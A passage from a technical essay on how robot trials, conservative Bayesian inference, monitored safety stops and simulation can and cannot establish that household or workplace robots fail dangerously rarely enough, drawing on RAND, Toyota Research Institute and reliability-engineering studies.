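Sometimes the only way to get the information is to go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil in California, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to extract. This strengthens the case for taking part of the irreversible step, though not necessarily all of it. If selling robots to 1% of homes revealed the truth within a year, the expected value would be 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 28, or about 27.9, close to the 28 expected from learning the truth without selling any first.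 But 1% of the homes provide only 1% of the operating hours, which may be too few to reveal a rare danger.

### When delay costs lives

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD notes that in climate policy, waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming continue. Kalra and Groves use the same reasoning to argue for releasing automated cars early. The abstract of their RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, states that waiting for large safety gains did not lead to fewer long-term deaths under any of the conditions they modelled.

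RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. The delay costs about half a million lives, even though drivers take up the later cars faster. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and says this had no influence on the report.)

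Kalra acknowledges that a public backlash after a crash could halt the self-driving car industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She concludes that the right time to deploy the cars is probably when their safety is somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver's and nearly perfect.

Another objection to early release is that regulators may not know when cars are 10% safer than human drivers. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car has reached a given level of safety. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power takes about 51 billion miles, far more than any company could drive before release. A regulator aiming for cars that are 10% safer might therefore approve cars that are 10% more dangerous. At 5% of American miles, such cars would kill about 160 more people a year than human drivers would.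 Those deaths are serious, but they are far fewer than the half a million lives saved over the following decades if the cars improve as the model assumes. The objection is much stronger if the cars don't improve, or if nobody notices that they haven't.

The harm from delaying robots depends on the work they would take over. If robots could replace 10,000 people in farming, fishing and forestry without killing anyone, each year of delay would lead to two or three deaths at the 2022 American death rate for those jobs. For 10,000 office workers, delay would lead to one death in about 17 years. In a warehouse, robots might mainly prevent strained backs, many of which heal, while adding a small risk of crushing someone. The harm from waiting a year for better evidence would then be mostly reversible, and the wait may prevent a death.

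## What a set of real robot trials can establish

Researchers usually test a learned policy on a real robot by having it attempt each task a few dozen times and scoring each attempt as a success or a failure. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 attempts per setting, because resetting the objects between attempts takes so much human effort and large policies run slowly. The conventional test in *RoboArena* (2025), a comparison of general-purpose policies, gives each policy 44 attempts spread over 17 tasks.

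Papers often leave out what a reader needs to interpret the score. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with learned control and found a trial count in only 70 of them. He found a definition of success in 98, but no two were the same. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the robot holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, another if it holds the object for half a second in simulation. (Both totals are minimums, because the survey may have missed some statements.)

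### What a perfect score shows

The rule of three slightly overestimates the upper bound when there are few attempts. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 13.9% after 20 attempts without a failure and 5.8% after 50. A robot that fails one attempt in eight would have a 7% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure.

The same bounds apply to dangerous failures if none occurred. To compare these bounds with hourly target rates, the table assumes that each trial lasts three minutes. It uses the American benchmarks of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ recordable injuries and 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of work.

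| Trials without a dangerous failure | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour | Multiple of the injury benchmark | Multiple of the death benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.0 | 260,000 | 180 million |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 100,000 | 73 million |
| 1,800 | 90 | 0.033 | 2,900 | 2 million |

After 50 clean trials, the bound is five orders of magnitude above the injury benchmark and almost eight above the death benchmark. The last row uses the number of real trials that Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) ran for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Even that many clean trials would leave the bound about three and a half orders of magnitude above the injury benchmark and six above the death benchmark. The Toyota trials also covered several policies, so each policy had fewer trials than the total.

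### Comparing two policies

Most robot trials have a more modest aim, which is to find out whether one policy succeeds more often than another. Let the true success rates be p₁ and p₂, with average p̄. The number of trials each policy needs is

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. With 50 trials per policy, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more. Distinguishing a 1% rate of dangerous failure from a 0.5% rate would take about 4,700 trials per policy.

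If researchers find no significant difference after 50 trials, then run a few more and test again, the extra test gives them another chance to declare a difference by luck, and the real error rate rises above 5%. Snyder and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test. The researcher fixes the largest number of trials and the total chance of a false conclusion in advance, and the method spreads that chance evenly over the trials. After each pair of trials, the running scores determine whether to stop and name a winner or continue.

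In a towel-folding experiment where two policies succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, this test would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each policy instead of the 50 that the researchers ran. In another experiment, where the robot had to put a carrot on a plate, the two policies succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, and the test had still not reached a decision after 100 trials of each. Stopping early saves work mainly when one policy is much better. It can't shorten a demonstration that failures are rare, because the upper bound on the failure rate falls only as trials without a failure accumulate.

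### Efforts at better practice

Researchers can disagree about what counts as success even when they watch the same trial. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two of them considered this a failure and one a success. They recommend writing detailed criteria before the trials, starting every policy from the same layouts, and alternating the policies without telling the evaluator which one is running. In their shirt-folding test, two policies had similar success rates of 72% and 80%, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. If each policy had started from a different mix of layouts, the researchers could easily have concluded wrongly that one was better.

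The Toyota team applied these rules on a larger scale when it compared policies trained on a single task with policies that had first learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks. Evaluators ran each policy 50 times per task and condition, in random order, and matched each scene to a reference image on a screen. Across all the tasks combined, the policies with broader training did better. The results also show that more detailed scoring gets more information from the same number of trials. On five new real-world tasks, the difference in success rate was significant for only two, but the difference in the share of steps completed was significant for four.

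The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because their samples are too small for the effects they report. To check the team's own scoring, reviewers who had not run the trials rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, and they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases. That much disagreement matters little when comparing success rates of 50% and 80%. But 1,000 trials without a recorded failure would support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and the same level of disagreement would leave about 23 of those trials in dispute.

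*RoboArena* covers a wider range of environments than ordinary tests do. Evaluators compare two policies at a time, and the project combines the results into a ranking. To check the ranking of seven policies, evaluators ran all seven on every task. Pairwise comparison is a good way to find the most capable policy, but the top-ranked policy may still be dangerous.

Better practice makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't bring the trials much closer to showing that robots injure people as rarely as they should. It is also too early to call better practice the norm, because researchers at Toyota's institute took part in three of these four efforts, and a third of the papers in Abuelsamen's survey give no clear trial count.

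### When trials are not independent

Every bound so far assumes that the trials are independent, but robot trials often aren't, because researchers reuse the same objects and layouts. In the towel-folding experiment, each policy's 50 trials were ten repeats from each of five starting layouts.

Suppose a maker runs m trials with each object, and ρ is the correlation between two trials with the same object. If v is the variance of a single outcome, the variance of the total for one object is

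mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Correlation therefore inflates the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the effective sample size. For 1,000 trials on 20 objects, 50 with each, and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is

1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8.

The 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 93 independent trials. If none of them included a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failure is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

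This is an approximation, since the formula describes variance and the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. The same correlation can arise in different ways:

- If 14% of objects are hazardous, with the robot failing in about 22% of trials with each, and all other objects are perfectly safe, the exact bound is 3.1%.
- If the failure probability varies smoothly between objects, following the beta distribution that statisticians often use for this, the bound is 1.4%.

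A clean record doesn't show which description is right, or even what the correlation ρ is, because every trial had the same outcome. The maker has to estimate ρ from more frequent events, such as dropped objects or task failures, and hope that dangerous failures cluster in a similar way.

More repeats with the same objects hardly help, because the effective sample size here can't exceed 100, the number of objects divided by ρ. Spreading the same 1,000 trials over 200 objects, with five trials each, would be much better. The effective sample size would then be about 556, and the bound would be 0.5%.

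Correlation can also make a long clean record suspicious. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If p is the probability of failure on any trial, and r is the probability that a failure follows a failure, then

P(no failure in n trials) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

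When r equals p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When r is 1, all the trials turn out the same way, and the probability of a clean record is 1 − p for any n. A robot with a failure probability of 1% would then have a 99% chance of a clean record even after ten million trials.

Assessors usually don't know r, so Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence in a system that is consistent with a slight doubt that tests are independent. With a 5% chance of positive correlation, this lowest confidence rose at first as tests without failures accumulated, then fell towards zero.

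As a simplified example, suppose there are three possibilities before testing. There is an 80% chance that the robot is good and fails dangerously in one trial in 10,000. There is a 15% chance that it is bad and fails dangerously in one trial in 100, with each trial independent of the others. There is a 5% chance that it is equally bad, but either all the trials fail or none do.

| Clean trials | Probability that the robot is good |
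|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 500 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 45% |

If the first 500 trials produce no failures, they almost rule out a bad robot whose faults the trials can reveal. But even a good robot would be expected to fail about three times in 30,000 trials, so no failures in that many trials suggests that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be too easy or that the scoring may miss failures. This reasoning assumes that even a good robot sometimes fails, so a long record without failures is less suspicious if there is a real chance that a good robot never fails.

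Most published tests run far fewer than 30,000 trials of a single policy. After 500 trials, though, almost all the remaining doubt comes from the 5% chance that the test can't reveal the danger. Checking the objects, scenes and scoring would reduce that doubt, but running more trials of the same kind would not.

### When trials do not resemble use

Trials can be independent of one another and still come from a mix of situations that doesn't represent ordinary use. Laboratory trials differ from ordinary use in their scenes, objects and the presence of an operator.

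Small changes to a scene, which happen in a home whenever someone moves a lamp, can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting layouts. After the lab was reorganised, they repeated the same layouts and the policy failed all eight trials. At the old success rate of 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row is about one in 4,400. Matching the layouts showed that something else had changed, but not what.

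Testing with familiar objects also makes a policy look better. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy on cleaning up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a white towel and a short blue mug like those in its training, but in only 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

The Toyota team included unfamiliar objects but left out changes that would have made a large share of the trials fail, because these would have provided little evidence about which policy was better. It also aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Both choices are sensible for comparing policies but wrong for estimating how often a robot will fail in use, because the researchers chose how difficult the test would be.

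The operator also affects the result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people who work closely with a robot know how to set up a scene so that it succeeds, and they recommend that someone else run the evaluation. An operator can also stop the arm before it hits something. This is the right thing to do, but it keeps out of the record the collisions that a safety test should count, because a robot in a home may have no one watching who could stop it.

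More trials don't correct an unrepresentative sample, and they can make a robot's maker more confident in a false conclusion. Suppose a household robot fails dangerously in one in 50 tasks when a pet is underfoot, never fails otherwise, and has a pet underfoot in 1% of tasks. Overall, it fails dangerously in one in 5,000 tasks. If it were tested in a laboratory without pets, 15,000 trials without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of one in 5,000, which happens to match the true rate. After 150,000 such trials, the bound would be one in 50,000, but the true rate would still be ten times higher.

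A small random sample from real use can therefore be more informative than a large staged one. A maker could draw 300 tasks at random from the logs of homes that agreed to share them, and recreate each one with its clutter, lighting and interruptions. If none led to a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would still be as high as 1%, but it would apply to the work the robots do in use, to the extent that the recreations were faithful.

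### What trials should record besides success

Task success and safety can point in different directions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies at flipping and serving a pancake:

| Policy | Successful trials | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | 0 |
| B | 11 of 17 | 2 |
| C | 4 of 23 | 0 |

Policy C was by far the worst at the task but never hit anything, while B succeeded much more often and had both collisions. The difference in collisions may be luck. If the policies were equally prone to collisions, both would happen during B's trials about 8% of the time. But the success rates alone don't show that there were any collisions.

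A scoring rule can also hide such events completely. In a sample report by the same researchers, a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray succeeds even if it knocks into other items. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated runs that ended in success although the robot had picked up the wrong object along the way. The RoboLab software logs wrong-object grasps and unintended collisions separately. Conversely, a robot that stops because it is unsure whether a pan is hot has failed at its task but may have prevented a burn.

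For evidence about dangerous failures, each trial should record at least:

- every unplanned contact, including what the robot touched and how hard;
- the closest the robot came to a person, and how fast it was moving at the time;
- slips, spills and drops, with the weight, temperature or sharpness of the object;
- every intervention, with the operator's reason for it.

A computer can score part of a robot's performance from sensor data. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write rules that a computer checks throughout a run, such as a minimum height for the gripper whenever it touches something. Each check produces a margin, which is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and the size of the margin shows by how much. Two robots that keep every rule get the same perfect pass/fail score, but their margins show which one came closer to breaking a rule.

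When an operator intervenes, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. If operators stepped in three times during 1,000 hours and nobody was hurt, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3.0 per 1,000 hours if all three interventions were needless, and 7.75 per 1,000 hours if each one prevented an injury. Reporting both figures is more honest than picking one. A maker should avoid rewarding operators for few interventions, because withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe, as Gao and colleagues point out.

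### Whether near misses predict injuries

Near misses happen often enough for a modest test to measure their rate well. As with harmful contacts and lost fingers, predicting injuries from that rate depends on the share of near misses that injure someone.

Suppose robots have 40 near misses in 1,000 hours and injure nobody. The near-miss rate is 0.04 per hour, but the share is unknown. By the rule of three, 40 near misses without an injury give an upper bound of 3/40 on the share. Multiplying the two gives

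0.04 × 3/40 = 3/1,000 injuries per hour,

exactly the bound that the 1,000 injury-free hours gave without any near misses. Counting near misses tightens the bound only if the maker learns the share from another source. To match the American injury benchmark, fewer than one near miss in about 3,500 could injure someone, and 40 harmless ones are far too few to show that.

Measuring the force of collisions can help a maker estimate the rate of injuries too rare to appear in the trials. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of trials, the robots make contacts above 50 newtons once every 10 hours, above 100 newtons once every 100 hours and above 150 newtons once in the full 1,000 hours. If contacts keep becoming ten times rarer with each additional 50 newtons, contacts above 250 newtons will occur about once every 100,000 hours. If tests on dummies show that injuries start at about that force, the maker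 can estimate a rate of about one injury per 100,000 hours.

The estimate holds only if violent contacts have the same causes as gentle ones. Gentle contacts may come from small errors in judging distance, while the most violent one may come from a software fault that swings the arm at full speed. The pattern of gentle contacts would not reveal that fault. A separate limit on the arm's force would make the extrapolation safer, because it would stop violent contacts whatever their cause.

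Near misses are therefore a reasonable guide to the rates of frequent kinds of accident with a well-understood physical cause, perhaps down to rates 10 to 100 times lower than the injury-free record alone can establish. They are better evidence that a robot is dangerous than that it is safe. A robot that often swings a knife close to people needs fixing even if it has never cut anyone. But a robot can keep its distances and forces within safe limits and still cause delayed harm, such as a fire from a blanket left on a heater.

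## Combining trial results with prior evidence

A few thousand clean trials leave the upper bound on a robot's failure rate far above any sensible target, but an assessor usually knows more about a robot than its trial record. An arm too weak to break a finger won't break one, however badly its policy behaves, and an engineer can establish that by calculation before the robot has run for an hour. Besides operation, three kinds of evidence bear on the failure rate:

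- Design analysis works out from masses, speeds and forces what the robot can physically do to a person.
- Verification checks a piece of software or hardware against a precise statement of what it must do, by proof, inspection or targeted tests.
- The history of similar systems can show how often earlier machines, built and checked in the same way, turned out to be as safe as their makers claimed.

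Prior evidence rarely gives a failure rate directly. Povyakalo and Strigini point out that claims that software fails rarely enough are often supported only by evidence of how carefully a company developed it, and that current knowledge of software engineering does not justify this inference. Such evidence can still make a low rate more believable.

Bayesian statistics can combine this belief with the trial record, as in the earlier forecasts from clean miles. The prior assigns a starting weight to each possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all of these weights, but after a clean record the result depends heavily on them. In one of those forecasts, two common priors gave answers that differed tenfold.

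### Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to automated cars. For a record without failures, it works as follows:

1. Choose the claim to support, that the failure rate is at most p, and the confidence C required in it.
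2. Choose a stricter value ε, the rate that the designers were aiming for.
3. State one belief from before the test: a confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than ε.
4. Fill in everything else in the way that is worst for the claim.
5. Update on n units of exposure without a failure.

In step 4, the assessor's remaining doubt, 1 − θ, could lie on any rate above ε. Rates between ε and p would still satisfy the claim, so the worst case puts all the doubt above p. A rate far above p would soon produce a failure, and a clean record would count heavily against it. The doubt is hardest to remove if it sits only just above p. The favourable part, θ, could lie anywhere from zero to ε, and the worst place for it is ε itself, where a clean record is least likely. The confidence in the claim is then at least

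θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[(C/(1 − C)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and supposed that a company was aiming for cars 100 times safer, so ε = p/100. If we are 90% confident before testing that the company has succeeded, and we require 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than p, the cars must drive ln(19/9)/(p − ε) = 0.747/(1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million.

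If the target for a robot is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and ε is again a hundredth of the target, the same calculation gives about 50 million hours instead of 200 million. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need ten years instead of 40.

The answer depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Miles without a death, cars | Hours without a death, robots |
|---|---|---|
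| 10% | 476 million | 346 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 198 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 105 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 50 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost exactly as many trials as the rule of three requires, and one who starts at 10% needs considerably more, so the method does not shorten every test. The saving also depends on ε. With θ at 90%, it disappears once ε exceeds about three-quarters of p, and no record, however long, can support a claim below ε.

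The 95% here is the assessor's probability, after the test, that these particular cars are safe enough, not a confidence level like RAND's. It is only as reliable as the assessor's belief before the test.

If an assessor is already 90% confident that robots injure people at one-hundredth of the rate at which American workers are injured, it takes about 66,000 hours without an injury to show that the robots' rate is no higher than the workers'. Agility's 65,000 hours would be nearly enough if its robots hurt nobody in that time, but the assessor would need good grounds for the 90% confidence, and the result would apply only to the same mix of work.

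### After a failure

Conservative Bayesian inference becomes much more demanding once the record includes a death. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, supported by a record with 43 deaths. RAND's method requires 5 billion miles for this claim, and Bayesian calculations with two common complete priors require about 6.4 billion. Conservative Bayesian inference with θ = 0.9 requires 79 billion, 12 to 16 times as many.

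The reason is that a belief in "a rate of at most ε" includes the possibility that the cars are almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, to allow for failures such as a burst tyre. If all cars with a rate of at most ε were that safe, even one death among them would be nearly impossible, so a death would be very strong evidence that the tested cars' rate is above ε. The worst case therefore places all of the probability θ at that minimum instead of at ε.

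The same happens with robots. After one death, the requirement rises from 50 million hours to 1.15 billion, compared with 316 million under the ordinary multiplier of 4.74. If the assessor could show that hardware faults alone cause at least one death in 10 billion hours even in the best robots, the requirement would drop to about 390 million hours. An assessor who expects some failures should therefore state, before the test, the lowest failure rate the robot could have.

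Zhao and colleagues defend the extra miles as necessary to avoid hidden optimism. The requirement does seem excessive for the record with 43 deaths. Over 79 billion miles, 43 deaths is a rate 16 times lower than the one claimed, and few people would still doubt the claim. The requirement is so high because the assessor stated no belief about rates between ε and p, the range that contains the observed rate. Stating such a belief would reduce the number of miles required, if there were evidence for it.

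### Where the prior confidence could come from

A prior confidence of 90% contributes more to the result than the test does. In the robot example, raising confidence from 50% to 90% through operation alone would take about 148 million hours without a death. An assessor who claims 90% based on design reviews should therefore be ready to argue that the reviews are as persuasive as those hours would be.

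Zhao and colleagues suggest first finding what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. No such history exists for a learned policy. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of robot models that pass the checks meet their safety goal, one would need 29 earlier models that passed, all of which met the goal. Checking just one of them against a goal of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour would take 20 billion hours of operation without a death.

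Verification can't supply the missing evidence either, because a household robot's policy has no full specification to check it against, and researchers cannot yet prove a large network correct. Experts can still estimate θ. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal interviews in which experts look at possible records of success and failure and say how much each would surprise them. This lets others inspect the experts' judgment, though it can't make up for missing evidence. If experts reasonably disagree about θ, the assessor should repeat the calculation across their range of values.

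The obvious objection is that the method assumes its conclusion. This objection dates back to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). As Ladkin (2005) summarises their point, anyone who wants to become confident through testing that software fails less than once in a million hours must already be confident of that before testing.

For extreme targets, the objection is largely right. Before the test, the assessor in the robot example was already 90% confident in a claim 100 times stronger than the final one, and 50 million hours of testing only halved the remaining doubt, from 10% to 5%. The calculation does at least show how much the prior and the test each contributed, so a regulator who rejects the 90% can substitute another figure and see how the conclusion changes. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the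 first 10 million hours of operation helped to persuade the experts, those hours are already reflected in θ and should not also be counted in n.

Doubt about the prior also matters for the people who meet the robot first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an upper limit for the chance of an accident the next time a system has to work:

(confidence in the claim) × (claimed rate) + (doubt) × (rate if the claim is wrong).

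Suppose we are 99% confident that a failure rate is 10⁻⁹, but it could be as high as 10⁻³ if that claim is wrong. The upper limit on the expected failure rate is then about 10⁻⁵, 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming a lower rate with the same 99% confidence would therefore hardly change the limit. Researchers cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful assessments were badly wrong, and call for data on how often this happens.

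### Making the claim about a safety function

A more promising approach is to make the safety claim about a separate mechanism rather than the learned policy. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a learned model can't provide the required guarantee alone, and proposes running a monitor beside it.

Suppose a robot's policy swings the arm dangerously close to someone once every 100 hours, and a monitored stop halts the arm each time except once in 10,000. Each dangerous swing is a demand on the safety function, meaning an occasion when it has to act to prevent harm. The rate of dangerous swings that get through is

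(1/100) × (1/10,000) = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Showing this rate directly would take 3 million hours without a failure. It takes 30,000 demands without a miss to show that the stop misses fewer than one in 10,000, and testers can trigger the demands with a dummy instead of waiting for them. At one demand a minute, a single test rig would finish in 500 hours, about three weeks.

The rate of demands must also be estimated from data. If the robots made 100 dangerous swings in 10,000 hours, the true rate could be somewhat higher than one per 100 hours. Multiplying the 97.5% upper bounds on the demand rate and the probability of failure per demand gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, with at least 95% confidence.

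A simple stop can also support a stronger prior than a learned policy can. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* deals with systems simple enough that they may never fail in a given setting. If we are 90% confident before testing that the stop misses at most one demand in a million, conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of provoked demands needed from 30,000 to about 7,500.

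*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Later tests on realistic demands supported this weaker figure with high confidence. Supporting it at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

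The multiplication is valid only under several conditions. One is that the provoked demands resemble those the policy produces in use, in speed, direction, lighting and the position of the person. Zhao and colleagues note that a safety system's chance of success depends on the mix of demands it faces, which shifts as the learned part changes. For example, a stop that always triggers for an arm swinging from the left may often fail to trigger for one coming from behind a cupboard door.

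The policy and the stop must also not fail for the same reason. Suppose 1% of dangerous swings happen because steam has blinded a camera, and the stop relies on the same camera. The stop then misses at least one demand in 100, and the rate of unstopped swings rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴ per hour. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call it unrealistic to assume that redundant channels fail independently. A dry test rig would not reveal the camera problem, but a test that exposed the camera to steam as often as a kitchen does would.

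Finally, the policy must be unable to override the stop, and stopping must itself be safe. A robot that freezes while helping a frail person out of a bath may cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent. Frequent needless stops are also hazardous, because owners may switch the function off. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes measuring the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains, and how much useful operation the monitor prevents.

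### What the log of a safety function must record

A safety function can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Salako and Muhammad studied the case where an automated car's safety monitor logs the number of failures but not their type. They compared assessors who were all 90% confident beforehand that the monitor met a very strict limit on both types of failure combined.

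Leaving out the types of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then matter enormously. If the calculation ignores the types, a finite run of correct decisions appears to be enough to restore confidence in the monitor. If it includes them, in the worst case no number of correct decisions may be enough. This is because the assessor's belief that the total failure rate was tiny is compatible with a good monitor never missing a danger, in which case a single miss proves that this monitor is not a good one.

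Evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make each type of mistake makes recovery possible again, but it can still take a thousand times as many correct decisions as one would estimate from a log that doesn't separate the types. These are worst cases, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive their limits from real accident rates. An assessor who knows only the total number of mistakes can be cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible split between the types and using the lowest confidence.

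Recording the type can be difficult for a robot's stop. If the stop does nothing, what happens next usually shows whether that was right. If it halts the arm, analysts can't see what would have happened otherwise, just as when an operator intervenes, and they have to reconstruct the likely outcome from the data before the stop. Salako and Muhammad's model doesn't account for errors in these judgments. Provoked tests avoid most of the difficulty because the tester knows in advance which swings would reach the dummy if the arm weren't stopped.

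### Hazards that depend on context

A distance sensor can detect an arm approaching a person, but other hazards have no simple detector. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a kitchen-cleaning robot that mixes bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. Every movement is slow and gentle, and each product is suitable for cleaning on its own. To detect the danger, a safety function would have to identify what is in the bottle and have a record of what somebody poured into the bucket an hour ago.

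Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, make the same point about handing over a knife, which a filter for collisions and forces can't recognise as dangerous. They want safety mechanisms that are separate from the robot's model, open to independent verification and impossible to bypass, including a gate that screens the robot's plans before it acts. But they acknowledge that existing detectors for unsafe plans, many of them language models, can hallucinate and get much worse in unfamiliar situations. Such a detector may be well worth having, but the calculation for the monitored stop can't be used for it, because testers can't provoke a representative sample of hazards that haven't been listed.

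Suppose a detector misses one in 100 hazards of the kinds its makers tested, and half of all others. If 20% of the hazards in real homes are of other kinds, it misses 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108 of all hazards there, or about one in nine. A test with 30,000 hazards of the familiar kinds would measure the one in 100 rate very precisely, but it would not show how often the detector misses hazards in real homes. The detector may also miss the same hazards as the policy, particularly if both were trained on the same images and text.

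For some of these hazards, a maker can replace the robot's judgment with a cruder rule that is easy to check. For example, the maker could limit the gripper to bottles with a code from an approved list that excludes bleach. Testers could then present thousands of bottles and count the mistakes. The robot would clean less well, and the rule would not protect against bleach the owner had already poured into the bucket.

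## What simulation can add

A simulator can run a robot through a million kitchen tasks without scalding anyone, which removes the harm that a long real test might cause. How much those runs show depends on what the maker uses them for:

- estimating average performance, such as the share of tasks the robot completes;
- estimating how often a rare failure occurs;
- searching for failures, which can show that they exist but not how often they occur.

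In all of these uses, the results describe a simulated robot until some other evidence connects them to the real one.

### Estimating average performance

Simulated success rates are usually wrong by some amount. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure that error and correct for it. Their method, SureSim, uses paired trials, which run the same situation once on the real robot and once in simulation. Testers run n pairs, plus N further situations in simulation only. If Y is the real score in a pair and f the simulated score, the estimate of the real robot's average score is

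(average of f over all n + N simulated runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term is the correction. If simulated scores are ten points too high on average, the correction is about minus ten points, so even a poor simulator doesn't bias the estimate. It does make the estimate less precise. With many simulated runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which has a variance of Var(Y − f)/n. The average of n real trials alone has a variance of Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ,

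Var(Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, which starts with a random movement and gradually removes the noise. It had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. They drew 60 pairs at a time, gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp, and added hundreds or thousands of simulated runs with objects from a library.

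| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated runs reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. But adding more simulation soon stops helping. As the researchers increased the extra runs for π0 to 50,000, the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 pairs.

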